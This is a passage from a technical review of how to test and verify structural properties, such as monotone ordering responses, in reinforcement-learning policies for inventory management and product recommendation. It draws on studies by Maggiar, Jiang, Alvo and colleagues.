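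Maggiar and colleagues calculate a separate score for each inequality, which helps locate a fault. In the example, the limit at 0 contributes 0.22 and the limit at −1 contributes 0.11. They average each score over products and demand histories, and then over a distribution of stock levels, which the researcher has to choose. They used the states the policy visits because they wanted to add the penalty to the training objective, and training already computes derivatives at those states. They acknowledge that a low score there doesn't guarantee that the property holds elsewhere.

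Even on the chosen states, finding no violations only limits how high the violation rate could be. If 300 independent tests find none, the true rate is probably below 1%, at the 95% confidence level. But consecutive days in the same shop resemble each other, so 300 days from a single run provide much less evidence than 300 separate starts.

### Training runs and controls

Training starts from random weights and processes the data in a random order, so running it twice produces two different networks. Testing one network supports a conclusion only about that network, which may be all that a shop needs before using it. Supporting a claim that reinforcement learning discovers a property requires testing many networks, and testing more states on one network doesn't help. If ten training runs all produce policies with the property, the training method could still fail about a quarter of the time,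 at 95% confidence. When Maggiar and colleagues tested the effect of their penalty on grocery data, they drew 200 training sets of each size and trained policies on each set with and without the penalty.

Controls test whether the result depends on what the network learned, and the most basic control is an untrained network. If an untrained network's response to stock is a straight line, it has an even chance of sloping downwards, so a correct direction in one network is weak evidence of learning. This control matters most when the policy's design favours the property, as Alibaba's formula does by subtracting current stock. If the untrained network's target hardly varies with stock, the order already falls by about one unit for each extra unit of stock. A match after training would then be stronger evidence of the formula's effect than of learning.

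A network trained on another objective provides a stricter comparison. Suppose a researcher trains one network to maximise profit and another to keep the shelf close to 8 units, regardless of profit. Both should order less as stock rises, so a monotone response to stock can't distinguish them. Their responses to price should differ, because a higher price makes a higher stock target more profitable but doesn't change the 8-unit target. A property is more likely to come from the reward if it appears only under the relevant objective.

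The comparison should also include simple rules. The constant order of 8 units satisfies the slope limit, as does a rule that repeats yesterday's sales. If these rules pass every test that the trained network passes, the check shows very little about the network's skill, and the researcher needs a tighter property or a comparison of profits.

Controls that should fail are also useful because they show whether the test can detect a fault. Li and colleagues created damaged copies of trained policies by altering the networks, for example by adding noise to their weights. They ran nine tests on 80 damaged copies that they had not used for tuning. The tests detected 84% of these copies on average, but one test detected only 54% in a task where the policy balances a pole on a cart. A policy that passes a test with such a low detection rate could still have serious faults.

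### When two decisions move together

Synchronised adjustment involves two actions, so the researcher has to record both. The obvious measure is their correlation, which is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relationship and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Jiang and colleagues base their test of orders and recommendations on this measure.

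A same-day correlation can miss a real relationship when there is a delay. Suppose a shop repeats a pattern of two days without recommendations and two days with them, and its orders follow exactly the same pattern one day later. The same-day correlation between recommendations and orders is 0. If the orders follow two days later, it is −1.

Trying many time lags and reporting the best one can make unrelated series appear related. A search from seven days before to seven days after covers 15 lags. If each lag had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the search would produce at least one 54% of the time. Seasonal patterns make this worse, because two series with the same weekly cycle will match well at some lag even if they are otherwise unrelated. The researcher should therefore choose the lag in advance, based on the delivery time or the time customers take to respond.

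A shared cause can also make two actions move together when neither responds to the other. Suppose a shop's demand forecast takes the values 20, 40 and 60. Its orders are also 20, 40 and 60, and its recommendation intensities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Three different rules would produce exactly this record, but they respond differently when a researcher overrides one action while keeping the forecast fixed:

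| Rule | Correlation in the record | Effect of raising the order by hand | Effect of raising the recommendation by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions follow the forecast | 1 | Recommendation stays the same | Order stays the same |
| The recommendation follows the order | 1 | Recommendation rises | Order stays the same |
| The order follows the recommendation | 1 | Recommendation stays the same | Order rises |

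This is a *perturbation test*, in which a researcher changes one input or outside condition and records how the actions change. More data from normal operation could not distinguish the three rules, because all three would always produce the same data.

The correlation can even have the opposite sign to the response. Maggiar and colleagues use a benchmark rule for a shop with two suppliers, one fast and expensive, the other slow and cheap. The rule looks at the total stock on the shelf and in transit, I, and orders from the fast supplier first:

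fast order = max(s_fast − I, 0)

slow order = max(s_slow − I − fast order, 0)

Let the fast target be 5 and the slow target 8. The two orders are substitutes. If the researcher keeps total stock at 0 and raises the fast order by hand from 5 to 6, the slow order falls from 3 to 2. But as total stock rises from 0 to 8, the fast order falls from 5 to 0 and the slow order falls from 3 to 0. Their correlation across those nine stock levels is positive, at 0.58, only because both orders are larger when stock is low.

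A network that outputs both actions at once needs a different version of the test. Neither action is an input to the other, so any agreement between them on the same day must come from the state they share. One action can still influence the other on later days. To measure this, the researcher starts two simulated shops in the same state with the same random demand, overrides today's recommendation in one, and attributes any difference in the following days' orders to the override.

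Perturbation tests can also change the environment. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doubling gravity for a policy that lands a spaceship and checking that it uses more thrust. A policy may take time to respond to such a change. The networks that Maggiar and colleagues trained receive the last 32 periods of demand, so after a sudden rise, it would take 32 periods for their input to contain only the higher demand. A test that stopped after five periods would measure only part of the response.

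The prediction for a perturbation test has to come from the best joint decision. In the earlier two-product example, that decision stayed the same when the price doubled, so a policy that did not respond would be behaving correctly.

### Metamorphic testing of policies

Software testers face a similar difficulty when nobody knows the correct output of a program. *Metamorphic testing* avoids it by checking how outputs relate to each other. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a factorial program: its result for n + 1 should be n + 1 times its result for n. Similarly, a structural check can test whether the order at a stock of 7 is no higher than the order at 6 without knowing the best order at either level.

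Gross and colleagues stress that such relations are necessary but not sufficient for correctness, and that many, like the slope limit, reveal few faults because they are trivial or too permissive.

Structural checks compare single actions, whereas Eniser and colleagues compare the outcomes of whole runs. If a policy succeeds from a hard starting state but fails from an easier one, it has made an avoidable mistake in the easier case. In their driving game, removing a car ahead makes a state easier, because a driver could still make the same moves as before. To test a policy, the researchers take a state in which it sometimes crashes, generate up to 500 harder versions by adding cars, and look for one in which it crashes less often.

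This test separates failures the policy could have avoided from those it could not. In the spacecraft game, at least half of the failures that Eniser and colleagues examined were unavoidable, so a test that counted every crash as a mistake would have overstated the policy's faults. In the driving game, they could compute which failures were avoidable. Their method found an average of 553 faulty states, while a perfect test would have found 589.

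Each fault found this way proves that a better policy exists, provided that the easier state really is easier and the researcher has measured the failure rates accurately. Eniser and colleagues estimated each rate from 50 runs, so some error remains. Finding no faults proves nothing about states outside the pool. The search also takes a lot of computing time, because every comparison requires complete runs of the policy. Eniser and colleagues allowed each experiment 24 hours on a machine with 48 processors.

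The method has spread beyond the original games. Gross and colleagues applied it to a pole-balancing policy and found more than 100 faults by starting the pole closer to upright. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* presents a way to generate the easier and harder states automatically for classical planning problems.

This test works in inventory management without a theorem about the best order. If the purchase cost falls from 4 to 3, a shop can keep its old orders and earn at least as much, so a policy that earns less on average at the lower cost must be making poor decisions there. Extra stock would not work as the easier condition because the shop has to pay to hold it.

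### Proving a property for a whole region

Testing can find violations, but it can't rule them out between the tested states. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a network that predicts whether people will reoffend. The predicted risk should never fall as any of four inputs, such as the number of earlier convictions, rises. For one person in the data, varying each input separately showed no violation, but lowering several inputs together raised the predicted risk. The separate tests missed this because each held the other inputs at that person's values.

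Liu and colleagues instead prove monotonicity for every point in a box, meaning every combination of inputs within stated ranges. Their method applies to networks built from *ReLU* units, which output their input when it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). The network's slope is constant as long as the same units stay on, so the method must find the most extreme slope among all the on-off patterns that can occur in the box.

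A network with two such units can represent the base-stock policy with a target of 8, for stock levels of zero or more:

order = 8 − ReLU(y) + ReLU(y − 8)

Let z₁ be 1 when the first unit is on and 0 when it is off, and let z₂ be the same for the second unit. The slope is then −z₁ + z₂. Between 0 and 8, only the first unit is on and the slope is −1. Above 8, both are on and the slope is 0. A slope of +1 would require the second unit to be on and the first to be off, but no stock level is both above 8 and below 0.

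The solver has to exclude such impossible patterns. It treats each z as a variable that must be 0 or 1, adds constraints that link it to the inputs, and searches for the smallest or largest slope. This is a *mixed-integer linear program*, a standard type of optimisation problem. For stock levels from 0 to 12, the smallest slope is −1 and the largest is 0, so the solver would prove the whole slope limit. Allowing fractional values of z would make the problem much easier, but it would prove only that the slope is at most 1/3, which is too loose to show that orders never rise.

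The number of possible patterns doubles with every unit, but solvers avoid checking most of them. Liu and colleagues verified networks with 100 units in under four seconds on a 48-core machine, though they consider exact solutions impractical at around 1,000 on-off variables. Two layers of the size Jiang and colleagues used would already need up to 768 of these variables. A solver that runs out of time can still settle the question if the bound it has reached is good enough.

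For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues split the network into blocks of two layers and prove that each block is monotone. This is sufficient for the whole network to be monotone, but not necessary. If one block reverses the direction of a response and the next reverses it back, the network may be monotone even though both blocks fail the check. Liu and colleagues therefore train the network so that every block responds in the right direction.

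The computation required reflects how hard the problem is in general. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that checking whether a ReLU network is monotonic is co-NP-complete. Given two states that violate monotonicity, running the network on both quickly confirms the violation, but every known method that can prove the absence of violations in any network can take exponential time. Wurm's proof turns a logical formula into a network that breaks monotonicity exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast check for all networks would also solve a well-known hard problem in logic. Certifying that small changes to an input can't push a network's output outside a permitted range is equally hard, which means that solvers built for that purpose can also check monotonicity.

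Networks with smooth units are even harder to check. Maggiar and colleagues use units that curve below zero, so the on-off method doesn't apply exactly to their networks. Liu and colleagues suggest replacing smooth curves with straight-line bounds, though this makes the result less precise.

According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), exact solvers of the kind Liu and colleagues used handle only small and medium networks, while newer methods that repeatedly divide the problem and compute quick bounds for each part can handle larger ones. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) instead builds the network as the difference between two parts that never decrease as their inputs increase. An upper bound on the output over a box of inputs is then the first part's value at the highest inputs minus the second part's value at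 the lowest. Computing this bound is orders of magnitude faster than using CROWN, an established method for bounding a network's output.

Such limits can show that every order stays within a permitted range, but not that orders fall as stock rises. They can also be loose. The base-stock network above computes the order as 8 + ReLU(y − 8) − ReLU(y). For stock levels from 0 to 12, the quick calculation places the order between −4 and 12, although it actually lies between 0 and 8. The paper therefore trains the network to make its limits tight.

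A successful proof covers every state in the box, including states that no shop could reach. A proof can therefore fail because of an impossible combination, such as a large delivery in transit for a product that the shop has never ordered. The researcher can easily check for this in the solver's counterexample, then add constraints that exclude such states.

Dehghan and colleagues avoid the search by building monotonicity into the network. Their policy uses only positive weights on the inputs that should raise the chance of acceptance, and combines the results in ways that preserve the direction of the effect. A higher value reported by the owner can therefore never make the policy less likely to accept a task. They contrast this with a penalty on sampled cases, under which the network can still violate monotonicity on other cases.

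Designing a network to guarantee a property makes the network somewhat less flexible. Maggiar and colleagues decided against such networks for inventory because they can be hard to train and don't enforce the other limits, such as the lower bound of −1 on the slope. Finding the property in the trained policy is also not evidence that training produced it, since the design already guarantees it.

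## Inventory ordering: properties the trained policies showed and broke

Maggiar and colleagues trained policies for five versions of the shop, using the same small network and training settings for each. They compared the policies' orders with what theorists had proved about each version, but did not use those proofs in training. For each of 40,000 simulated products, the network received the price, the costs, the current stock and the last 32 periods of demand, but not the probabilities that generated the demand. Training used only one demand history per product, which is all a real retailer would have. They then tested each policy on 100,000 new products for 500 periods.

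### Matches with the theory

The clearest match came from the shop with instant delivery, where a base-stock policy is optimal. Maggiar and colleagues picked three products at random, varied the stock and plotted the orders. Each plot was an almost perfectly straight line with a slope of −1, so one extra unit of stock cut the order by one unit. The trained policy earned an average of 4,548.95 per period, 0.41% less than the 4,567.58 earned by the best policy, which uses the true demand probabilities. A fairer comparison is a rule that estimates the probabilities from the same 32 periods of demand and then applies the newsvendor formula, and it earned exactly as much as the trained policy.

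The researchers also checked the network's targets by taking its order at zero stock as the target and comparing it with the true target for 1,000 products. The two agreed well, though less closely when demand was erratic and therefore harder to estimate. The network trained on only three products had roughly the right slope but poor targets, probably because the slope is the same for every product, while the target depends on price, costs and demand together and so takes many products to learn.

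The table summarises the results for all five versions.

| Version of the shop | Reward against a benchmark | Orders in the plots |
|---|---|---|
| Instant delivery | 0.41% below the optimum | Fall one for one with stock |
| Delivery delay of 2 to 7 periods, lost sales | 0.29% to 3.79% above a standard rule | Right overall shape, but rise with stock in places |
| Perishable goods lasting 2 to 7 periods | 0.51% to 0.73% below the best base-stock rule | Mostly as expected, with some breaks |
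| Two suppliers, delays of 0 and 1, customers wait | 0.36% below the optimum | Close to the optimal rule |
| Returns to the supplier allowed | Not measured separately | Close to the optimal rule |

For perishable goods with a shelf life of two periods, plots for four products showed slopes between −1 and 0, as the theory requires. The policy earned 23% more than a base-stock rule that ignored spoilage. It earned 0.73% less than a base-stock rule whose target the researchers had optimised separately for each test product, even though base-stock rules have the wrong form for this problem. With a shelf life of three periods, the orders for some products violated monotonicity.

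The shop with two suppliers tests whether a network can coordinate two decisions. The two-target rule described earlier is optimal when the fast supplier delivers at once, the slow one takes one period, and customers wait if stock runs out. With targets of 5 and 8, the slow order should stay at 3 units until stock reaches 5, then fall by one unit for each extra unit of stock. The learned orders for several products followed this pattern very closely.

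Maggiar and colleagues also trained policies for lost sales, with a fast delay of two periods and slow delays of four to nine. Compared with the same two-target rule, which is not optimal for lost sales, the policies went from 0.35% worse at the shortest slow delay to 1.68% better at the longest. As the slow delay grew, the slow order approached a constant, hardly varying with the stock on the shelf. Theorists have proved that a constant slow order becomes optimal as the delay grows without limit, so this looks like another match. But the plots cover only one product with nothing in transit, a situation that would rarely occur.

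If the shop can return goods, the best policy has a lower and an upper stock limit. It buys up to the lower limit, returns anything above the upper limit and does nothing in between. The trained policy followed this pattern for the plotted products.

Maggiar and colleagues judged all these matches by eye, from plots of a few products at one moment. They reported no violation rates and no comparison with untrained networks. The match for instant delivery is still convincing, because a slope of −1 is a very specific requirement and the rewards confirm that the targets were nearly right. The plots for the other versions show that networks can learn the expected shapes, but not how consistently they do so.

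### Violations when deliveries take time

When deliveries take time and customers don't wait, no simple formula gives the best policy. Maggiar and colleagues therefore compared their network with two standard rules. One is a base-stock policy applied to all stock on the shelf and in transit. The other is the *vector base-stock rule*, which builds on Morton's bounds and places several limits on the order. For a delay of two days, the rule is:

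order = max(min(s₀ − shelf − arriving tomorrow, s₁ − arriving tomorrow, s₂), 0)

The target s₀ covers demand today and over the next two days, s₁ covers the next two days, and s₂ covers the day the order arrives. In the earlier shop with exactly three customers a day, these targets are 9, 6 and 3. With 6 units on the shelf and none in transit, the three limits are 3, 6 and 3, so the shop orders 3. With an empty shelf and 6 units arriving tomorrow, the limits are 3, 0 and 3, so it orders nothing. Both match the optimal orders worked out earlier.

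The trained policy earned more than either rule, even though both rules used the true demand probabilities. As the delay increased from two periods to seven, its advantage grew from 0.29% to 3.79% over the vector rule and from 0.79% to 5.68% over the ordinary base-stock policy.

These comparisons don't measure how far the policy was from the optimum, but results from smaller problems suggest it was close. Alvo and colleagues used the same training method on 16 lost-sales problems that Zipkin had solved exactly. All 192 of their training runs came within 0.25% of the lowest possible cost, the smallest gap they could detect.

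Other training methods have been less reliable. Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues (2018), in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?*, applied the general-purpose method A3C to problems with lost sales, with two suppliers and with several supply-chain stages. On six of Zipkin's problems, Alvo and colleagues put A3C's costs at 3.0% to 6.7% above the optimum, even when the training settings for each problem were chosen from about 250 options. Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Inventory Management*, say deep reinforcement learning has had mixed results in practice so far. The structural matches that Maggiar and colleagues found may therefore not carry over to policies trained in other ways.

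Despite its high reward, the policy with delivery delays broke the slope inequalities. Maggiar and colleagues plotted its orders for a delay of two periods, varying the stock on the shelf and the delivery due next period. The orders had the right overall shape and stayed roughly within the limits of the vector rule, but in some places they rose as stock increased. For a delay of five periods, the irregularities were more frequent in plots that assumed no later deliveries were on the way.

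Both standard rules, by contrast, satisfy all the inequalities. An extra unit of stock reduces their orders by one unit or not at all, and under the vector rule a recent order counts towards every limit that an older one does. A manager who chose a policy by the structural check alone would therefore have rejected the one that earned the most.

### Why the reward doesn't remove the violations

The irregular orders lay mostly outside the small region of visited states on which training had concentrated.

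A change to the weights that affects orders only in states that never occur leaves the total reward the same, so training does not favor it. Orders in rare states affect the reward only slightly. If a faulty order costs the shop 100 and the shop meets that state once in 10,000 periods, the average loss is 0.01 per period, or about 0.0002% of a reward of 4,400. Each adjustment that improves orders in common states can also shift orders in rare ones, because the same weights determine both.

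The results for the shop that can return goods show that the problem is a lack of relevant experience rather than an inability to learn. Under steady demand, that shop needs to return goods only in the first period of a run, if it starts with too much stock. Maggiar and colleagues started runs with large surpluses, and one relevant period in 100 was enough for the policy to learn the upper limit. With 40,000 products and 1,000 passes through them, training included 40 million first periods. So starting runs in unusual states can correct some faults without any theory, but long delivery delays create far too many combinations of stock to cover them all.

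### Penalising violations during training

Maggiar and colleagues instead added the theory to the training objective. In each period, they subtracted a penalty for every inequality the policy broke:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × sum of max(0, breach)²

Each violation is the amount by which a slope exceeds its limit, as in the penalty score described earlier, and λ sets how much the violations count. A policy for a delay of L periods has L slopes, each with an upper and a lower limit. Ranking the slopes adds L(L − 1)/2 comparisons, so a delay of seven periods gives 35 inequalities in total.

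Suppose a slope is +0.1 when it should be at most 0. The squared breach is 0.01. If λ is 100, the penalty is 1, which is negligible beside an average reward of about 4,300. If λ is 100,000, the penalty is 1,000, almost a quarter of that reward. The researchers tried values of λ from 100 to 1,000,000.

The penalty had little effect on the reward. Across six delays and five values of λ, the change ranged from a gain of 0.07% to a loss of 0.26%, which occurred with the longest delay and the largest penalty. Maggiar and colleagues attribute such losses partly to slower learning, because they stopped training after 1,000 passes whether or not the policy had finished improving. The theory predicts a small effect, since the best policy satisfies the inequalities and enforcing them doesn't exclude it. The original policy also already behaved sensibly in the states that determined its score.

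In plots for delays of two and five periods, the orders from policies trained with the penalty came much closer to the required shape, including in regions that training rarely covered. The penalty applied only to visited states, so it did not guarantee this improvement. Liu and colleagues, whose work on proving monotonicity appeared earlier, apply their penalty at points drawn uniformly from the whole input range. This covers unusual states directly but requires choosing the range first.

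### A test with real grocery demand

Demand in the simulated shops was steady, so the policies were unlikely to reach unfamiliar states. To find out what happens after a shock, Maggiar and colleagues used weekly sales data from Corporación Favorita, an Ecuadorian grocery retailer. They trained policies on 26 weeks from 2013 that included no Christmas, and tested them on 30,000 products over 162 weeks. The test period included several Christmas peaks and a surge in demand after an earthquake in April 2016.

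They drew 200 training sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 10,000 products, and trained two policies on each set, one with the penalty and one without. The table shows the average reward per period for three of the sizes.

| Products in the training set | Median without penalty | Median with penalty | Mean without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,119 | 2,134 | −4.37 billion |
| 1,000 | 2,198 | 2,200 | −734,987 |
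| 10,000 | 2,240 | 2,240 | 2,232 |

The penalty helped the typical policy little, raising the median by 0.69% with 100 products and by less than 0.01% with 10,000. But the means show that some policies trained without it failed catastrophically. If 199 of the 200 policies trained on 1,000 products had earned the median, the remaining one would have had to lose about 147 million per period to produce that mean.

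The paper also gives means for the policies with the penalty, but they match the medians for the policies without it to two decimal places, so one set is probably a copying error. The means are more likely to be wrong, because the paper's percentage gains agree with the medians. The distribution for 1,000 products still supports the main conclusion, because the rewards with the penalty were more tightly grouped and included fewer very poor results.

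Maggiar and colleagues traced one of the failures. A policy trained without the penalty held more stock from the start than the one trained with it, and after the earthquake it bought more and more. For one product, the two policies placed similar orders at stock levels up to about 300 units. Beyond that, the policy trained without the penalty kept ordering however much stock it had, which raised its stock further and led to more orders.

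Ordering more when stock is higher can make stock grow quickly, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a shop sells 50 units a week and has 300 in stock. Its policy orders 60 units a week at that level and 0.1 units more for each extra unit of stock. Stock rises by 10 units in the first week and by 11 in the second. After a year, the shop holds about 14,400 units and orders nearly 1,500 a week. If the order had stayed at 60, it would hold 820. A monotone response prevents orders from growing with stock, but it doesn't guarantee that stock will stop growing.

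The grocery test is good evidence that violations with almost no effect on an ordinary score can later become very expensive. It is weaker evidence that a structural check would have identified in advance which policies would fail. Maggiar and colleagues compared two ways of training but did not test whether the policies with the most violations were the ones that failed. They also did not train comparison policies with a general penalty on steep responses, which might have prevented some of the failures without using inventory theory.

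### Building structure into the policy

A penalty discourages violations but can't rule them out. A designer who knows the exact form of the best policy can instead build that form into the policy. When delivery is instant, Maggiar and colleagues suggest removing stock from the network's inputs and having the network produce a target, from which a fixed formula subtracts the stock. This always gives a base-stock policy, and they report that it performs better than the unrestricted network. But they consider the approach fragile, because a small change in the problem can make the built-in form wrong.

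The Alibaba policy designed by Xie and colleagues uses the same subtraction, but its target can vary with the stock and incoming deliveries, which is useful when a base-stock policy is not optimal. In the shop with three customers a day, the same total of 6 units called for an order of 3 in one state and 0 in the other, so the network would have to produce a target of 9 in the first state and 6 or less in the second. Xie and colleagues expect the target to depend mostly on demand forecasts, but they report no test of this.

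Xie and colleagues chose the design mainly to make training easier. General-purpose reinforcement-learning methods have many settings, and a poor choice can ruin the result. In simulations where a base-stock policy was optimal, the researchers counted how many combinations of settings they had to try with two such methods before beating the method Maggiar and colleagues used. The base-stock form reduced the number from 17 to 11 for DDPG and from 32 to 7 for PPO. Across three simulated scenarios and three training methods, it lowered the test cost in eight of nine cases.

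The subtraction helped partly by keeping stock within a narrower range during training. The network trained on each state in that range more often, so it learned faster. It trained less on stock levels outside the range, where sensible orders depend on the formula and on the target not rising too quickly with stock.

On Alibaba's data, the base-stock form accounted for only part of the improvement. Xie and colleagues also had the network calculate its output as a weighted sum of past demand, forecast demand and a constant. This keeps orders in proportion to a product's sales, so one network can handle products that sell 10 or 10,000 units a week. With neither form, DDPG's share of days out of stock was 10.1 percentage points higher than with both, and it held goods for 6.1 days longer. Adding only the base-stock form reduced the first gap to 6.0 points but not the second, which was 6.5 days.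 The demand-based form alone did better on both measures than the base-stock form alone.

Rawat says the resulting policy has a form "that operators can read". Operators can read the target and see how it leads to the order, but they can't see why the very large network calculates that target from its 190 inputs.

Monotone networks, described earlier, fix only the direction of a response. *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy* (Ault, Hanna and Sharon, 2020) was an early attempt to use monotonicity to make a reinforcement-learning policy acceptable to public authorities. Its controller scores each permitted combination of green lights and chooses the highest-scoring one. Ault and colleagues call such a controller *regulatable* if each score is monotonic in every input, such as the number of waiting cars or the time they have waited.

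Ault and colleagues' scoring formula multiplies each input by a weight, raises the result to a power and adds the terms, with an adjustment for the time needed to change the lights. It has 256 adjustable numbers for a standard four-way junction. Training the formula directly with a standard method did not produce a reasonable policy, so they trained a neural network and adjusted the formula to imitate its choices. In a simulation of a real junction, the best version reduced delays by up to 19.4% compared with the controllers that cities commonly use.

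Ault and colleagues required monotonicity so that officials could trace a change of lights to a change in traffic and adjust the weights if necessary. They did not derive it from a simplified model of traffic. Their requirement allows either direction, so a controller that gave longer queues lower priority would still count as regulatable. A structural property derived from a theorem is stricter because it specifies the direction.

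Alvo and colleagues built a different type of structure into a network for a warehouse that supplies many stores. An ordinary network could learn strange rules, such as sending more goods to store 7 whenever store 11 has plenty of stock. Their network uses the same weights for every store and bases each store's calculation only on that store's own information and a short summary of the whole system. With 20 to 50 stores, it performed better after training on 4 demand histories than an ordinary network did after training on 256. The design applies the same rule to every store but doesn't guarantee that the rule is monotone.

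### When a departure from a simple rule is an improvement

A trained policy can depart from a textbook rule without being faulty. Alvo and colleagues also used the Favorita data, with lost sales and delivery delays of four to six weeks. They compared a trained network with rules that forecast total demand until after the next delivery and then raise total stock to a chosen percentile of that forecast. The network earned up to 22% more than the best of these rules. Its advantage was smaller when missed sales were more costly, because shops then hold more stock and lose fewer customers.

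To understand the difference, the researchers worked out which percentile each of the network's orders matched. The network tended to order up to a lower percentile when the shop was about to run out before the delivery arrived. This makes sense when customers don't wait. As in the example with three customers a day, those who leave today won't use any of tomorrow's delivery, so more of it will remain than the percentile rule assumes.

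This inspection supports the view that the network had learned a real feature of the lost-sales problem. However, it relies on patterns in ordinary operation rather than a perturbation test. Alvo and colleagues adjusted for differences between products, but seasonal changes in demand could still explain part of the relationship.

Maggiar and colleagues found a similar departure with instant delivery. They trained one network to forecast Favorita's demand and used the newsvendor formula to turn each forecast into a stock target. A second network, which learned to place orders directly, earned 0.62% more over 85 weeks and 0.85% more over 156 weeks, while usually holding less stock. The difference in stock was largest around Christmas. The newsvendor formula treats each week separately, so it does not account for how long the shop may have to store unsold goods after the peak. A structural check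 that required the newsvendor target every week would have counted the better policy's lower stock as a fault.

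## Stock and recommendations: the test for synchronised adjustment

Jiang and colleagues looked for synchronised adjustment in a simulated shop where one trained network orders stock and another recommends products. Their paper appeared as a preprint in October 2025. Neither co-author Yijie Peng's dblp bibliography, updated in January 2026, nor co-author Jinhui Han's undated *Publications* web page lists a journal or conference version.

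In an earlier paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Solving Management Problems* (2024), an overlapping team, Jiang, Liu and colleagues, trained one policy to make both decisions, a second to order stock while recommendations were random, and a third to recommend while orders were random. The joint policy earned higher and more consistent rewards than either of the others, or than the two combined. The 2024 paper compared only rewards, whereas the 2025 paper also examines how the networks behave.

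### The simulated shop

The shop sells 5 products to 20 customers over runs of 100 steps. Orders take a fixed time to arrive, and customers wait if a product is out of stock. As in the two-day model, a recommendation makes a customer more willing to buy, and part of the effect lasts into the next step. Each run begins with random stock levels and random willingness to buy.

Both networks learn from the shop's total profit, but they act separately, and neither receives the other's current decision as an input.

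In this simulation, recommendations help mainly by steering customers to products that the shop can supply. They can't increase expected demand, because each customer's purchase probabilities for the five products add up to 1, so the shop can expect 20 purchases per step whatever it recommends. They also can't direct demand towards products with a higher margin, because all five have the same price and costs. In the two-day model, by contrast, the customer may buy nothing, so a recommendation can create a sale.

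Jiang and colleagues ran four tests of behaviour:

| Conditions | What they plotted | Proposition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Net inventory and recommendation intensity over time, for one product | 1, and partly 2 |
| Normal operation | Recommendation intensity against relative efficiency and profitability | 2 |
| Wave-shaped shocks to demand | Recommendation intensity over time | 3 (demand smoothing) |
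| Wave-shaped shocks to willingness | Orders placed during the delivery time after each shock | 4 (adaptive ordering) |

The paper relies on visual inspection of all four plots and reports no correlation, violation rate or margin of error for any of them. It also doesn't state the simulation's selling price, holding cost or penalty for late sales, so readers can't check whether the simulation meets the price conditions of Propositions 3 and 4.

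### Net inventory and recommendations over time

For one product, Jiang and colleagues plotted recommendation intensity, added up over all 20 customers, alongside *net inventory*:

net inventory = current order + stock on the shelf + goods in transit − unmet demand

The paper describes the two series as highly synchronous. It says the product is representative but doesn't explain how it was chosen or describe the other four products.

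Net inventory is more useful here than order size, which varies with existing stock even when the target is fixed. Under a base-stock policy with a target of 30, a shop with 10 units on the shelf and 12 in transit orders 8. With only 4 on the shelf and the same 12 in transit, it orders 14. Net inventory, including the new order, is 30 both times. If the ordering network restocks to a target, changes in net inventory therefore reveal changes in that target, which we would expect to rise with recommendations under Proposition 1.

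But the network may not restock to a target. Suppose it ordered 4 units at every step, while the recommendation network promoted whatever was piling up. Net inventory would rise and fall with random variation in sales, and recommendations would follow it. The plot would look synchronised, even though only the recommendations would be adjusting. Supporting Proposition 1 would require a perturbation test.

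### Efficiency and profitability

Proposition 2 relates the best recommendation to two comparisons between products. Jiang and colleagues extended both measures from two products to five. For product i and customer j, they define:

RME = (R̄ − R_ij) − sum of (R̄ − R_kj) over the other products k

RMP = I_i − sum of I_k over the other products k

Here R_ij is the customer's willingness to buy the product, R̄ is its upper limit, and I_i is the stock on the shelf. In the reported results, recommendations were generally stronger for products that scored highly on both measures, and the network promoted only some products.

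The original profitability measure used order quantities. Replacing them with stock is reasonable because the one-period shop starts empty and receives its order at once, so its stock equals its order. Two other changes matter more.

The original measure stops rising once the shop has enough stock to meet all possible demand, so with one customer, a second unit adds nothing. The new measure keeps rising past that point, so if all 20 customers could buy at most one unit of each product per step, a product with 50 units would score higher than one with 30, even though neither could run out in that step. Extra stock may still justify a recommendation because it costs money to hold, but Proposition 2 covers only one period and doesn't address that cost.

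The new measure also subtracts the total stock of the other products instead of their average. If one product has 10 units and the other four have 5 each, its score is 10 − 20 = −10. If it has 30 units and the others have 20 each, its lead doubles from 5 units to 10, but its score falls to 30 − 80 = −50. The measure ranks products correctly at any one moment but can mislead when a plot combines different moments.

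The test also needs input values from just before the decision. A full recommendation raises willingness to its upper limit, leaving no room for further growth. If the researchers measured willingness after the recommendation, a strong recommendation would lower its own efficiency score. The paper's notation does not make clear which values the test uses.

The profit tables also raise doubts about how selective the recommendations were. The following estimate is not in the paper, and it assumes that the revenue figures cover one run of 100 steps. In the main experiment, each unit of recommendation intensity cost 0.025. When Jiang and colleagues trained networks with a cost of 0.05, revenue net of recommendation costs was 120.64 lower. If sales and recommendations stayed about the same, the drop came from the extra 0.025 per unit, so the shop used about 120.64/0.025, or 4,826, units per run.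 The maximum is 5 × 20 × 100 = 10,000, so the average intensity was about 0.48. If the shop recommended less at the higher cost, the average in the main experiment must have been above 0.48.

Results from a version with ten products support the same figure. Net revenue was 124.22 lower than in the five-product version, and recommending five more products to 20 customers for 100 steps, at an average intensity of 0.5, would cost 125.

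An average intensity near one half could mean that the network promotes some products strongly and others not at all. But a shop that recommended only a few products to each customer would have little reason to double its recommendations when its stock doubled. An untrained network could also average about one half, if its raw outputs centre on zero and the function that converts them to intensities maps zero to the middle of the range. Comparing the distribution of intensities before and after training would show how selective the network had learned to be.

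### Recommendations after a demand surge

To test demand smoothing, Jiang and colleagues added waves to customer demand. The waves had the same length for all five products but peaked at different times. Recommendations moved in the opposite direction to demand. The researchers write that "following demand surges that raise inventory levels, the agent reduces recommendation effort", and they consider this consistent with Proposition 3.

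But the proposition involves no outside demand shock, and it links more stock on a given day to relatively more recommendation that day. If the surges raised stock, as the paper states, this reasoning suggests stronger recommendations, not weaker ones.

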